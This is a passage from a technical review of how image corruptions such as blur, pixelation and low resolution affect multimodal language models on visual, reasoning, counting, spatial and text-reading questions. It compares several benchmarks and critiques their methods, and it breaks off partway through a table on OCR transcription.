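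That benchmark, also called LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that seldom occur online. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other images, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid. The rest add stickers, geometric shapes or digital glitches. The evidence from difficulty is the weakest of the three, because Li and colleagues set the top intensity so that either people or a standard vision model would do no better than chance. A benchmark designed to be that hard will be harder than ImageNet-C whether or not its images are unfamiliar. The distance measure doesn't have this problem. Both benchmarks start from ImageNet photographs, so the difference between 40 and 70 must come mostly from the distortions and the choice of images.

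Familiarity explains several results that the patch hypothesis does not. Dark and compressed photographs are very common on the web, and they lower scores only slightly in VLM-RobustBench. Upside-down scenes and colour negatives are rare, and each lowers scores by about 10 points even though every edge is preserved. Elastic distortion is also rare. But blur is one of the most common faults in photographs, and it still does the most harm in MLLM-IC. Training on blurred pictures can't restore detail that strong blur has removed. Familiarity and lost information probably both matter, but no experiment described here separates them, since that would require models with known amounts of each corruption in their training data.

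### Visual questions and reasoning questions

Including the image raises the accuracy of the nine models in VLM-RobustBench by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, but only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro. Corrupting the image normally can't lower accuracy by more than this visual gain. In the table, the share lost is the average drop divided by the average visual gain.

| Corruption | MMBench drop | Share of gain lost | MMMU-Pro drop | Share of gain lost |
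|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, high | 30.7 | 66% | 8.7 | 73% |
| Elastic distortion, high | 25.3 | 54% | 8.6 | 72% |
| Zoom blur, high | 11.7 | 25% | 9.0 | 76% |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 22% | 4.2 | 35% |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 22% | 1.4 | 12% |
| Glass blur, low | 8.1 | 17% | 5.5 | 46% |

Drops in points understate how much corruption harms reasoning questions. Across all 133 settings, the average drop is about 1.1 points on MMMU-Pro and 2.5 on MMBench. But the models answer many MMMU-Pro questions from language priors, without relying on the image, so corruption doesn't affect those answers. As a share of what the image contributed, the average loss is larger on MMMU-Pro, at 8.2% against 5.5% on MMBench.

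Only four of the nine models lose a larger share on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, and the median loss is about the same on both (5.2% and 5.5%). Gemma-3-12B, which loses 24.2% on MMMU-Pro, raises the average there. The difference is clearer in each model's worst single setting, where seven of the nine lose a larger share on MMMU-Pro, though picking the worst of 133 results exaggerates losses most where the visual gain is small. Severe corruption therefore still harms performance on reasoning questions, but the evidence that everyday corruption causes larger relative losses on them than on visual questions is weak.

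The effect of a corruption depends on the kind of picture as well as the kind of question. Zoom blur, which smears the image outwards from its centre, removes three times as large a share of the score on MMMU-Pro as on MMBench. Inverting the colours does more harm on MMBench, and turning the image grey lowers scores by 3.2 points there but only 0.4 on MMMU-Pro. This makes sense if many MMMU-Pro images are diagrams, tables or sheet music. A diagram is just as readable in white on black, but it is useless once blur has run its small labels together. Questions about everyday photographs are often about colour.

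Saxena and colleagues also list the categories that lose most. On MMBench, questions about image style and attribute comparisons lose 5.3 points each, followed by questions about images that combine text with structure, such as diagrams. On MMMU-Pro, the largest losses are in art (4.8 points), music (3.9) and economics (3.7). Art and music questions are about the picture or score itself, so general knowledge helps less. The 532 questions cover 30 subjects, with only about 18 questions each, so the order could easily change with a different sample.

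Models can sometimes answer questions about a visible scene without a detailed image. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four models on GQA with images reduced to as little as five pixels on the longer side and then enlarged to their original size. The models still kept a median of at least 56% of their above-chance accuracy. They may have used the few patches of colour that remained, such as blue across the top half, along with language priors. The experiment had no run without images, so it can't separate these two effects, and the 56% doesn't measure how well the models use visual information.

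### When accuracy rises under corruption

Qwen3-VL-4B scored half a point higher on average on MMMU-Pro when the images were corrupted. The counts of changed answers help explain this gain. In a typical setting, corruption turned 2.4% of the model's answers from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, or about 13 losses and 15 gains out of 532 questions.

One would expect changes this evenly balanced from a model that is mostly guessing, and its results under a different prompt support this reading. When Saxena and colleagues asked it to think step by step instead of replying with a single letter, its clean accuracy hardly changed (32.1% instead of 31.5%), but corruption now lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on average. On MMBench, where the model relies on the image far more, corruption lowers accuracy by about 1.9 points even without that prompt. None of these results suggest that corruption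 makes images easier for the model to interpret.

A few settings also produced small average gains across all nine models. Slight noise and some brightness changes raised MMBench accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points, or one or two questions per model. Saxena and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from gains this small.

Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, make a much stronger claim. They report that models sometimes do better on images that people would consider worse, particularly in tasks that need reasoning, and suggest that corruption may suppress distracting detail and draw the model's attention to what matters. They tested three open-weight models with Gaussian noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog. Averaging their published scores over the five corruptions gives these changes from clean accuracy, in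 points:

| Model | MathVista | ScienceQA, image questions | MMMU | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | +1.5 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −4.6 | −3.2 | −2.1 | −14.0 |

MathVista contains mathematical questions about figures and photographs, and MMMU-Pro is derived from MMMU. Both LLaVA models do gain from corruption on MathVista, but they get only 23.3% and 26.5% right on clean images. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gets 61.6% right on clean images. Fog leaves its score unchanged, and the other four corruptions lower it by 4 to 9 points. If corruption removed distractions, it should help a competent model at least sometimes. The gains appear in models that can barely do the task, which again suggests that corruption changed their guesses. Testing the models without images would have helped to settle this, but the published comparison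 doesn't include such a test.

The explanation based on attention is also weak. Xing and colleagues show that LLaVA-1.5's attention on ScienceQA images becomes more concentrated under corruption, and take this as a sign of sharper focus. But the model's accuracy on those questions fell slightly on average, because it dropped more under snow and fog than it rose under noise and blur. Attention also became more concentrated as the corruption grew more severe, which would happen too if the model found fewer usable regions in a ruined image. The other evidence, an analysis of the words that the model's internal layers favour, centres on one picture of a germinating plant.

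Other results in the same experiment cast doubt on differences of about a point. When the team cleaned the corrupted images with restoration software before testing, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored exactly 0.00 on ScienceQA's image questions for all five corruptions, and LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 31.0 on MMMU for all five. A model that reads the images would be unlikely to give such uniform results. A fault in how the evaluation software ran the tests or extracted the answers seems more likely, and it may also have affected the scores without restoration.

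Corruption can also do damage that accuracy doesn't measure, so even a reliable gain in accuracy would need further checking. *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (2025) criticises common measures for missing changes in the structure of a model's predictions. A model's answers may become less stable even when its score stays the same or rises by a question or two.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Detail, Better Answers*, report higher accuracy on optical illusions and other misleading images after deliberately reducing some of them to 80p, a very low resolution. Blurring may well help with an illusion that depends on fine texture. But their method also adds white masks, guide lines and worked examples to the prompt, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much the lower resolution contributed.

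## Scene description, object recognition and counting

People often assume that models can still recognise the overall scene in a corrupted image but miss details and get counts wrong. For example, a model would still recognise a street market in a blurred photograph but might miscount the stalls.

Corruption plausibly harms scene description less than fine-grained recognition or counting because the evidence for a scene type is spread across more of the image. In a beach photo, the sand, water and sky each fill many patches, and any one of them suggests the scene type. A chair's missing leg or the markings that separate two species of sparrow may take up only a few patches. Counting also depends on clear boundaries, since two people who blur together look like one. Damage to a few image tokens can therefore change a count without changing the type of scene.

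*Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) proposes a related mechanism. An image combines coarse patterns, such as broad areas of light and dark, with fine ones, such as edges and texture, and each range of fineness is called a frequency band. According to the paper, a model's attention filters these bands and focuses on fewer of them when the question is about local details. If a corruption destroys one of those few bands, the model has little other information to use.

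*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example of captions losing detail as glass blur gets stronger. A LLaVA model with a vision encoder trained to resist attacks described one picture as a table with a vase of flowers at the first blur level, a table with a vase at the second, a room with a window at the third, and a window with a view of trees at the fourth. The flowers disappeared first, as the claim predicts, but then the description of the whole scene changed too. With a different encoder, the caption still mentioned the flowers at the third level. This is only one picture, and a caption can leave out something the model would have identified if asked.

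### Accuracy by ability in MLLM-IC

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* presents MLLM-IC, a benchmark designed to compare abilities. It groups 34 narrow abilities into five broader ones, and its reduced version has 50 questions for each narrow ability. The table shows the average accuracy of 11 models on the benchmark's corrupted images.

| Ability | What the questions are about | Accuracy on corrupted images |
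|---|---|---|
| Global context | The atmosphere or general layout of the scene | 69.4% |
| Instances and parts | Individual objects and their components | 61.8% |
| Logical reasoning | Deductions, predictions and comparisons based on the image | 61.6% |
| Knowledge reasoning | Conclusions that need outside knowledge | 53.6% |
| Spatial perception | The position, orientation and arrangement of objects | 53.0% |

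All 11 models score highest on global context, but this doesn't confirm the claim about gist, because the scores measure accuracy on corrupted images rather than the accuracy lost to corruption. The clean average of 65.0% covers all the abilities together, so it can't show how far each one fell. Corruption lowers that average by only 4.9 points, while global context and spatial perception are 16.4 points apart, so most of that gap probably exists on clean images too.

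The appendix gives some losses for one model, DeepSeek-VL. Between the lowest and highest severity of blur, its performance falls by 0.25 on recognising objects and their parts and by 0.17 on spatial perception, although accuracy is lower on spatial perception. Geometric changes have very little effect on global context.

Part of this difference may be a floor effect. Averaged over all corruptions, DeepSeek-VL scores 69.4% on instances and parts and 59.1% on spatial perception, so it has less to lose on the spatial questions. The reported drop is nearly 50% larger on instances and parts than on spatial perception. After a correction for guessing, it is about a third larger if the appendix's "percentage drops" are shares of accuracy, and about an eighth larger if they are percentage points. The correction assumes four options per question and uses the two averages in place of the scores at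 the lowest severity. The drop is larger on instances and parts under either reading, but this result covers only one model and one group of corruptions.

### What disappears at low resolution

Unlike MLLM-IC, Res-Bench scores each ability on both good and poor images. Li and colleagues selected 1,200 questions with images larger than 1,344 pixels in both width and height, then shrank each image to 12 sizes, from 1,344 pixels on the longer side down to 112. They discarded questions that two strong models both answered correctly without the image, so language priors should help less than usual.

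Their own analysis combines abilities into six groups. Between the smallest size and the largest, the fitted line rises by only about 2 points for coarse perception, which covers image style and scene understanding, and by about 46 for reading text. Fine-grained perception falls between these extremes, but it includes questions about attributes, locations and counts, which behave very differently.

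The table shows these tasks separately. The accuracies are averages for GPT-4o, Kimi-VL and MiniCPM-o-2.6, calculated from the detailed results of Li and colleagues. The last column gives the rank correlation between image size and accuracy, averaged over all eight models tested. A correlation of 1 means accuracy rises at every step up in size, and 0 means no trend.

| Question type | Questions | Accuracy at 1,344 pixels | Accuracy at 112 pixels | Retention | Rank correlation, eight models |
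|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene understanding | 100 | 82.7% | 79.0% | 96% | 0.23 |
| Image style | 100 | 74.7% | 70.0% | 94% | 0.09 |
| Object location | 42 | 51.6% | 46.8% | 91% | 0.09 |
| Counting | 117 | 53.3% | 42.2% | 79% | 0.54 |
| Comparing objects | 78 | 81.6% | 62.8% | 77% | 0.53 |
| Spatial relations | 122 | 57.9% | 41.8% | 72% | 0.66 |
| Object attributes | 41 | 64.2% | 29.3% | 46% | 0.84 |

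This is the best support for the claim about gist. The models understand a scene almost as well from a thumbnail as from the full image, but they lose more than half of their accuracy on object attributes. If the questions have four options, an accuracy of 29.3% is barely better than guessing. There are only 41 attribute questions, so each one changes a model's accuracy by 2.4 points. Still, all eight models show the trend, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95.

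Some of the attribute questions may involve unusually small objects. About 9% of Res-Bench questions come from HR-Bench, a set made to test perception in high-resolution images. If many of the attribute questions come from HR-Bench, the loss would be smaller for objects of ordinary size.

The three models answer only about half of the counting questions correctly at full size, and they lose 11 points at 112 pixels. If all the questions have four options, like the example in the appendix, the models keep only about 61% of their above-chance accuracy at that size. Most of the loss occurs below 336 pixels. At 336 pixels, counting accuracy is less than 4 points below its full-size score, while attribute accuracy is still more than 23 points below its own. The trend varies between models. The correlation between image size and counting accuracy is 0.89 for MiniCPM-o-2.6 but −0.43 for LLaVA-OneVision,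 which counted slightly better on smaller images.

Smaller images also produce fewer image tokens in most of these models, which might lower accuracy even if no important detail were lost. To check this, Li and colleagues added blank borders to 224-pixel images, which gave the model more tokens but no new information. Overall accuracy changed by about a point at most. Enlarging the images to 448 pixels with software that tries to reconstruct missing detail raised overall accuracy by 2.8 points. Lost detail therefore seems to matter more than the number of tokens.

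Style recognition is less robust than Res-Bench suggests. In VLM-RobustBench, style questions were among those that lost the most. One likely reason is that shrinking a painting preserves its colours and composition, while noise and distortion change the texture that helps distinguish a watercolour from a photograph. A model may still recognise the scene in a corrupted image when it can no longer identify the style.

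### Recognising objects and fine categories

Corruption seems to do little harm when a picture has one large subject. *Dysca* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures generated from written prompts, such as a white kettle on a lawn, so the correct answers come from the prompts rather than from hand labelling. Its 20 perception tasks include three coarse ones (style, background and colour) and 17 others, which cover subjects such as animals, plants, landmarks, celebrities and clothes.

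The 26 models' scores changed by −1.3 to +1.6 points on corrupted images. The average change was almost exactly zero, and 11 models improved. Without the images, the models scored about 35%, so language priors can't explain why corruption barely changed their scores.

The Dysca test was mild, though, because Zhang and colleagues left out the corruptions that stopped people from judging a picture's style or content. Most of the prompts also name a single subject, which probably fills much of the picture, so many patches show it. And an average over 20 tasks can hide a large loss in one. The result suggests that models name prominent objects about as well under moderate corruption, but it doesn't show the same for a small object in a crowded scene.

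Dysca's clean results also show that fine-grained questions aren't always harder than coarse ones. The models do well on landmarks and everyday objects, which count as fine-grained, but worse on style, which counts as coarse. Among the animal questions, they do poorly on marine life. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pictures of sea creatures are harder to collect, so a fine category may be hard because the models saw few examples of it, regardless of image quality.

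*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) examines where recognition fails inside a model. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read the correct answer from a model's internal vectors. They tested the vectors from the vision encoder, those from the projector, and those from which the language model produces its response. The table shows the results for InstructBLIP.

| Where the answer is read | Original images | Corrupted images |
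|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| After the projector | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| Response vectors | 95.0% | 90.5% |
| Written answer | 70.0% | 69.5% |

Corruption lowers the score of InstructBLIP's encoder by less than 3 points, but even on clean images the model's written answers score 28 points below the encoder. InstructBLIP is an old model, and the gap for the newer LLaVA-NEXT is only about 3 points on the same clean images. For fine categories, however, *Response Wide Shut?* still traces most of the weakness to the language model. The encoder's vectors contain the distinctions and the language model fails to put them into words, so sharper images would help little.

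In a test with chess pieces, models also started out weak and lost comparatively little. For *BYO-Eval*, Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025) rendered controlled scenes in 3D software and asked eight models to name the type of a single chess piece. The models averaged 52% when the camera stayed at a fixed distance and 45% when it moved between 1.7 and 7.5 metres away. GPT-4.1 fell from 68% to 56%, but four of the eight models changed by 3 points or less. Moving the camera back leaves fewer pixels for the object, as downsampling does, though it isn't a corruption. Guessing among the six types of piece would score about 17%, so the models could tell them apart to some extent.

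The broadest test on everyday photographs can't separate these abilities because its results combine all the questions. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, 2024) used 3,000 images and 16,000 questions from VQAv2, a large general question set, and applied 14 corruptions at five severities. The 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 lost 8.4% of its clean accuracy, and the 13B version lost 9.2%. The loss on counts or fine categories could be much larger than these averages.

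PNP, which uses one network to caption the image and another to answer the question from the text alone, lost 31% of its clean accuracy in that study, about three times as much as the other systems. The fall was so uniform that it is more likely to come from a difference between the clean and corrupted runs than from captions of corrupted images leaving out relevant details. PNP scored 64.8% on clean images and between 41.8% and 46.0% under all 14 corruptions. Even changes in brightness, which lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by less than 2 points, apparently lowered PNP's by almost 19.

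### Counting on clean images

Multimodal models count poorly even when images are uncorrupted. On sharp chess scenes, the eight models tested by Arnould and colleagues averaged 74% with one to four pieces, 52% with five to nine, and 28% with ten or more. GPT-4.1, the best of them, fell from 94% to 54%. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025), which used other synthetic images, also found that errors grew with the number of objects, though most models made only small errors with fewer than ten. Textured objects and backgrounds also made counting harder.

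Poor vision only partly explains counting errors. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, examined seven models layer by layer and traced the errors to the last step, where a model converts its final internal vector into a word. Retraining only that output layer raised accuracy by up to 21%. *Response Wide Shut?* also attributes much of the weakness in counting to the language model. If the visual evidence reaches the end of the network and the model still writes the wrong number, a low score on corrupted images is weak evidence of what the corruption destroyed.

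Models also tend to answer with the number of parts a thing usually has. *CounterCount* (2026) tests this with pictures of things that have an unusual number of parts. When the researchers kept the parts to be counted sharp and heavily blurred everything else, average accuracy across 16 models rose by 4.3 points. The blur helped because it made the subject harder to recognise, which hid the clue that led models to the usual number. Ordinary blur may instead lower accuracy, since it makes the parts hard to separate while the subject stays recognisable.

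### Counting on corrupted images

The most direct test of counting under corruption also comes from *BYO-Eval*. Arnould and colleagues rendered chess scenes with one to four pieces at five levels of blur. The table shows three of them, and its last column shows how far the model's count was from the true number on average at high blur.

| Model | Low blur | Medium blur | High blur | Average error, high blur |
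|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.3% | 74.0% | 55.0% | 0.7 pieces |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.6% | 76.0% | 51.0% | 1.4 pieces |
| Llama-4-Scout | 63.9% | 59.0% | 25.0% | 8.2 pieces |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 44.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 5.7 pieces |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.0% | 39.0% | 26.0% | 4.6 pieces |

Average accuracy falls by 4 points from low to medium blur, and by another 18 points from medium to high. These five models average 80% on sharp boards with the same numbers of pieces, so they appear to lose about half of their accuracy under heavy blur. Counting lost a much smaller share in Res-Bench, even at the smallest image size.

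The figures for low blur are doubtful, however, because four of the five models have the same accuracies in another table, whose caption describes counts of 1 to 21 pieces and doesn't mention blur. The fall in accuracy from medium to high blur doesn't depend on those figures. The blur test on chess scenes used 191 images, fewer than 40 per level, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

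Accuracy alone can hide how much worse the counts get. Llama-4-Maverick gets 40% right at both medium and high blur, but its average error grows from 0.7 pieces to 5.7. Llama-4-Scout is wrong by more than 8 pieces on average, although no board has more than four. Arnould and colleagues suggest that blur merges pixels and creates the illusion of extra objects. That might explain a small overcount, but it hardly explains errors this large.

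Language priors are a more likely explanation. A full chess set has 32 pieces, and if about 28% of Llama-4-Scout's answers were 32, that would be enough to produce its average error. The prompt told the models that this was not a real chess game, but Llama-4-Scout seems to default to the standard game in other tests too. When asked to locate a piece on an unblurred 4×4 board, it often answered 7, which is the last row or column of a standard board numbered from zero. Blur may make such errors more common by hiding how the image differs from a standard game.

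Covering part of an object has the opposite effect. When playing cards overlapped, both GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Scout counted too few, and Llama-4-Scout missed up to five cards on average at the greatest overlap. Counting errors under corruption therefore don't all go in the same direction, so a user can't correct for them by always adjusting the count up or down.

Latif and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers*, compared counting with other question types under 18 image corruptions. They used five models and the DARE dataset, which has four categories:

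- Count: mostly questions that begin with "how many".
- Order: mostly questions about where things are.
- Trick: questions about definitions, possibilities and numbers.
- VCR: questions about explanations and likely events, which need common sense.

In Latif and colleagues' charts, accuracy is roughly 30–55% for Count and 30–60% for Order, compared with 45–70% for Trick and 40–65% for VCR. Like the MLLM-IC averages, these figures don't show how much accuracy was lost. The pattern across categories was fairly smooth under image corruption. Count stood out mainly when they corrupted the wording of the questions, which caused larger swings in accuracy for Count than for any other category.

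People answered about 80% of the corrupted questions correctly, with similar scores in all four categories. The counting questions were therefore not unusually hard to answer from the corrupted images, and the low counting scores are a weakness of the models. Latif and colleagues treat the 80% as a 20% drop, which assumes that people would have answered every clean question correctly. Their main condition also corrupted the image and the question together, which makes the effect of the image harder to isolate.

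*SpaceDG* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning on degraded images, provides the clearest sign that counting may be especially sensitive to corruption. For each type of question, it measures the correlation between image degradation and model performance, which is highest for counting and judging whether an object is present, and lowest for judging how the camera moved. But these correlations don't measure how much performance drops. A small loss that every model shares can produce a higher correlation than a large loss that varies between models, and a task that models can barely do on clean images will show little correlation with degradation.

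The evidence on counting is thin. Res-Bench has 117 counting questions but varies only the resolution, and *BYO-Eval* blurs only chess and poker scenes. Neither *SpaceDG*'s correlations nor the charts from Latif and colleagues give a loss in accuracy. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) includes a counting task with corrupted images, but most of its 13 questions are nearly impossible to answer exactly, such as one showing a flock of 250 to 280 birds. The task was meant to test whether models express uncertainty, so it provides almost no evidence of how much accuracy is lost.

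Models seem to count badly on clean images and worse on heavily blurred or very small ones. It is still unclear whether corruption harms counting more than object recognition, because *BYO-Eval* didn't blur the images in its recognition test. A better experiment would test both tasks on the same corrupted images, and vary the number of objects separately from the severity of the corruption.

### Spatial questions

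Spatial reasoning is the clearest example of an ability that is weak even on uncorrupted images. *Response Wide Shut?* traces this weakness to the vision encoder, which captures what is in the image much better than how it is arranged. In *BYO-Eval*, GPT-4.1 could tell from a sharp image when two chess pieces were on the same row, but it never gave the right distance when they were four or more rows apart.

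Training can improve a model's answers to spatial questions without any change to the images. Li and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 628 spatial images, each at all 12 sizes. Its average accuracy on comparing objects and judging spatial relations rose from 45.4% to 60.7% on the same test images. The training images came from two of the question sets used in the test, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with the style of question. Even so, a 15-point gain suggests that missing pixels were not the main problem.

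Corruption adds more to this weakness on some questions than on others. In Res-Bench, the three models lost about 5 points on the location of a single object but 16 on the relations between objects. A coarse patch of colour can be enough to show that something is on the left. A model has to identify both objects to say which is behind the other, and it may need to see where one covers the other. *SpaceDG* found a similar pattern, with questions about objects more sensitive to degradation than questions about the camera's position and movement.

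## Reading text, charts and tables

In Res-Bench, shrinking the images harmed text reading far more than scene understanding. Text depends on small details, and one misread character can change an answer. Questions about charts or receipts often require reading several numbers.

### Why text is fragile

Pixelation replaces each square block of pixels with its average colour. If a printed letter is 12 pixels high, blocks of 4, 6 and 8 pixels leave it 3, 2 and 1.5 blocks high. A capital E needs at least five rows, three for the bars and two for the gaps, so none of these block sizes can show its shape, though the shades of the blocks may still hint at which letter it was. A person 300 pixels tall in the same photograph would be 75, 50 or about 38 blocks high, which is plenty for recognition.

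Context can make it possible to work out a missing letter, but often not a missing digit. For example, "resta_rant" is easy to complete, while a price of 1_.50 has ten possible values. The exceptions are numbers that can be worked out from the rest of the page, such as a total below a list of legible prices. *OCRBench* (2023) measures how much familiar words help by comparing how well models read dictionary words and the same words with their letters shuffled.

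Small reading errors also compound. Suppose a question requires reading 12 digits from a table, and errors are independent. A model that reads each digit correctly 99% of the time gets all 12 right 89% of the time. If corruption lowers the rate per digit to 95%, the model gets all 12 right 54% of the time.

The information needed to read a chart is concentrated in small areas, such as its labels. In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) masked about 7% of each chart and tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions. Masks over labels and other important regions lowered average accuracy by 11 points, while masks of similar area placed without regard to content lowered it by 4 or 5. The models often answered without mentioning that anything was missing.

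### How OCR-Robust chose its corruptions

OCR-Robust, which Cheng and colleagues released in June 2026, has 812 questions that require both reading and reasoning. One part has 482 questions about documents, scene text, receipts, handwriting, screenshots and written mathematics problems, and the other has 330 about charts (150), tables (100) and geometry diagrams (80). The team tested 18 systems under five corruptions at three severities. GPT-4o judged the answers that didn't match the expected wording. People checked all 367 of these judgments and disagreed with three.

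The team chose the five corruptions from 18 candidates in a pilot with six models and 100 questions. To make the corruptions comparable, they adjusted each one until the image had changed by a set amount according to LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people. The table shows the share of their accuracy on clean images that models lost, averaged over four such amounts of change.

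| Corruption in the pilot | Mean relative loss | In the final five |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46% | No |
| Glass blur | 45% | Yes |
| Elastic distortion | 31% | Yes |
| Motion blur | 29% | Yes |
| Defocus blur | 27% | No |
| Shifted colour channels | 23% | Yes |
| Snow | 22% | Yes |
| Gaussian noise | 12% | No |
| Brightness | 6% | No |
| Fog | 4% | No |
| Frost | 2% | No |

At the same estimated visual difference, pixelation therefore does over 20 times as much harm as frost. This makes sense for text, because pixelation and blur damage the strokes of every letter, while noise leaves most edges in place and fog mainly lowers the contrast.

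The team's selection of corruptions raises the average loss. In the pilot, the five corruptions it kept caused an average loss of 30%, compared with 14% for the 13 it dropped. But leaving out pixelation makes worst-case losses look smaller, since including it would have lowered many worst-case scores.

Losses were smaller on the main benchmark than in the pilot. Averaged over the 18 systems, the same five corruptions reduced accuracy by only about 6% of its clean value on documents and scene text, and by 9% on charts, tables and geometry. The choice of models doesn't explain the gap, because the five pilot models with published main results lost between 4% and 16%. The gap could come from the pilot's different set of questions, or from the final benchmark's fixed settings, which only approximate the pilot's distances.

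### Documents compared with charts and tables

Cheng and colleagues' main finding is that image corruption lowers performance more on charts, tables and geometry diagrams than on documents and scene text. The table shows averages over the 18 systems, and its first two rows are calculated from the published scores.

| Measure | Documents and scene text | Charts, tables and geometry |
|---|---|---|
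| Average retention | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Average retention without each system's worst setting | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Worst-case retention | 0.826 | 0.676 |

The two kinds of content are almost equally robust in most settings, and the gap comes mainly from one or a few very harmful ones. (Averaging the published worst-case scores gives slightly higher figures, 0.83 and 0.69.) One of the 18 systems, a pipeline that reads a transcript, does slightly better on charts and tables in its worst setting, although the paper describes the pattern as holding for every model.

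Chance may explain a small part of the gap. The chart and table set has fewer questions, so its scores vary more, and the lowest of 15 scores tends to be lower when scores vary more. This can't account for a difference of 0.15 that appears in 17 of 18 systems.

Image size is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. The team set most corruptions in pixels, such as a motion blur 5 to 7 pixels long, and did not scale them to the image size. If the charts and tables are smaller images with smaller letters than the document scans, the same blur covers more of each character, and the gap partly reflects text size.

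Scores may understate how fragile this content is, because models can answer some questions without the image. GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of all the questions correctly this way. In the chart, table and geometry set, about half of its correct answers without the image were to geometry problems whose wording contained all the necessary conditions, so corrupting the image can't make them unanswerable.

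### Shifted colour channels

Cheng and colleagues identify shifted colour channels as a main cause of the gap. A digital image stores red, green and blue in separate channels. This corruption moves each channel by 3, 4 or 5 pixels in a random direction, like a badly aligned colour print. At the highest severity, several models lose more than 40% of their clean accuracy on charts, tables and geometry.

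A black stroke on white paper is dark in all three colour channels. If the stroke is two pixels wide and the channels move far enough apart, it becomes three thin strokes in cyan, magenta and yellow. A thick bar or a large headline keeps a black centre and only gains coloured edges. Small axis labels, thin lines and table entries are therefore damaged most.

The shift also changes colours, but this probably explains little of the loss, even though a thin red line may no longer match the red square in the legend. Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *CHAOS* that only 2% of questions in ChartQA, a large set of questions about charts, need accurate colour, and OCR-Robust takes its charts from ChartQA. The split strokes are a more likely cause. Turning the shifted images grey would test this, because it would remove the false colours but leave the extra strokes.

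The size of the gap may also depend on the pilot questions the team used to choose the five corruptions. When the team repeated the selection on 1,000 random resamples of those questions, shifted colour channels made the final five in only 44% of them, compared with 98% for elastic distortion. Charts and tables might have looked less fragile if another corruption had replaced shifted colour channels.

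### Which corruptions harm charts most

Shin and colleagues also tested ten corruptions at two severities. For each question, the models had to identify the false statement about a chart. The three models average 78% on clean charts, and the table shows how far that average falls on corrupted ones.

| Corruption | Drop, lighter setting | Drop, heavier setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 14.0 | 27.0 |
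| Defocus blur | 15.7 | 26.3 |
| Motion blur | 7.7 | 21.0 |
| Contrast | 8.3 | 19.0 |
| Impulse noise | 11.0 | 13.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Pixelation | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Brightness | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Saturation | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression | 4.7 | 4.3 |

Blur does the most damage, which is consistent with small labels being the weak point. Pixelation does much less damage than in the OCR-Robust pilot, probably because the blocks are smaller relative to the text.

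Part of the loss from blur may come from models declining to answer. At the heavier setting, the models asked for clarification or flagged poor quality in 109 of 900 answers about blurred charts and in 6 of 2,100 answers about images with other corruptions. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 31 points under heavy motion blur and flagged 25 of the 100 images. An answer is scored as correct only if it identifies the false statement, so a request for a clearer image presumably scores zero.

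The scores may also contain a copying error. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have identical accuracies and numbers of flagged images for contrast, Gaussian blur and impulse noise at the heavier setting.

Moured and colleagues set the severity levels by testing 42 participants, who first saw a chart at the worst of ten levels, then at milder levels until they could read it. The easy level is roughly the strongest at which 90% of participants had answered correctly, and the hard level is the strongest at which anyone did. On 2,500 ChartQA questions, five general-purpose models lost 2 to 10 points even at the easy level, 10 to 21 at the middle level and 27 to 46 at the hard level.

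Speckle did the most harm overall and fading the least. At the middle level of corruption, InternVL2's score fell from 85.1% to 43.6% under speckle but only to 82.6% under fading. In this benchmark, speckle means dark and light blobs scattered over the chart, which can completely cover a digit. It is much harsher than the fine grain usually called speckle.

Models can't guess the answers to most chart questions. When a black image replaced the chart, four of the best models scored between 8% and 18% on ChartQA. They got some answers right from general knowledge, such as the leading cause of death in the United States, and others by estimating the missing number in a sequence. Such estimates are more likely to count as correct because the scoring accepts numbers within 5% of the right answer. Drops in chart scores therefore reflect lost visual information better than drops on questions that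 models can often answer from the text alone.

Models trained specifically on charts did worse than general ones in this test, but some of the evidence is unreliable. Three of the five specialists lost 28 to 32 points even at the easy level. For ChartAssistant, one of the three, the main results give an accuracy of 79.9% on clean images, while the appendix implies 56.6%. With the lower figure, its loss at the easy level would be about 8 points instead of 32. The clean scores reported for a second specialist, ChartInstruct, are also inconsistent.

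### Transcribing the text first

Cheng and colleagues tested two language models both with direct access to the images and with transcripts from PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. Using transcripts might seem safer because a specialized model transcribes the text.

| System | Content | Clean accuracy | Average retention | Worst-case retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with the image | Documents and scene text | 60.6% | 0.986 | 0.882 |
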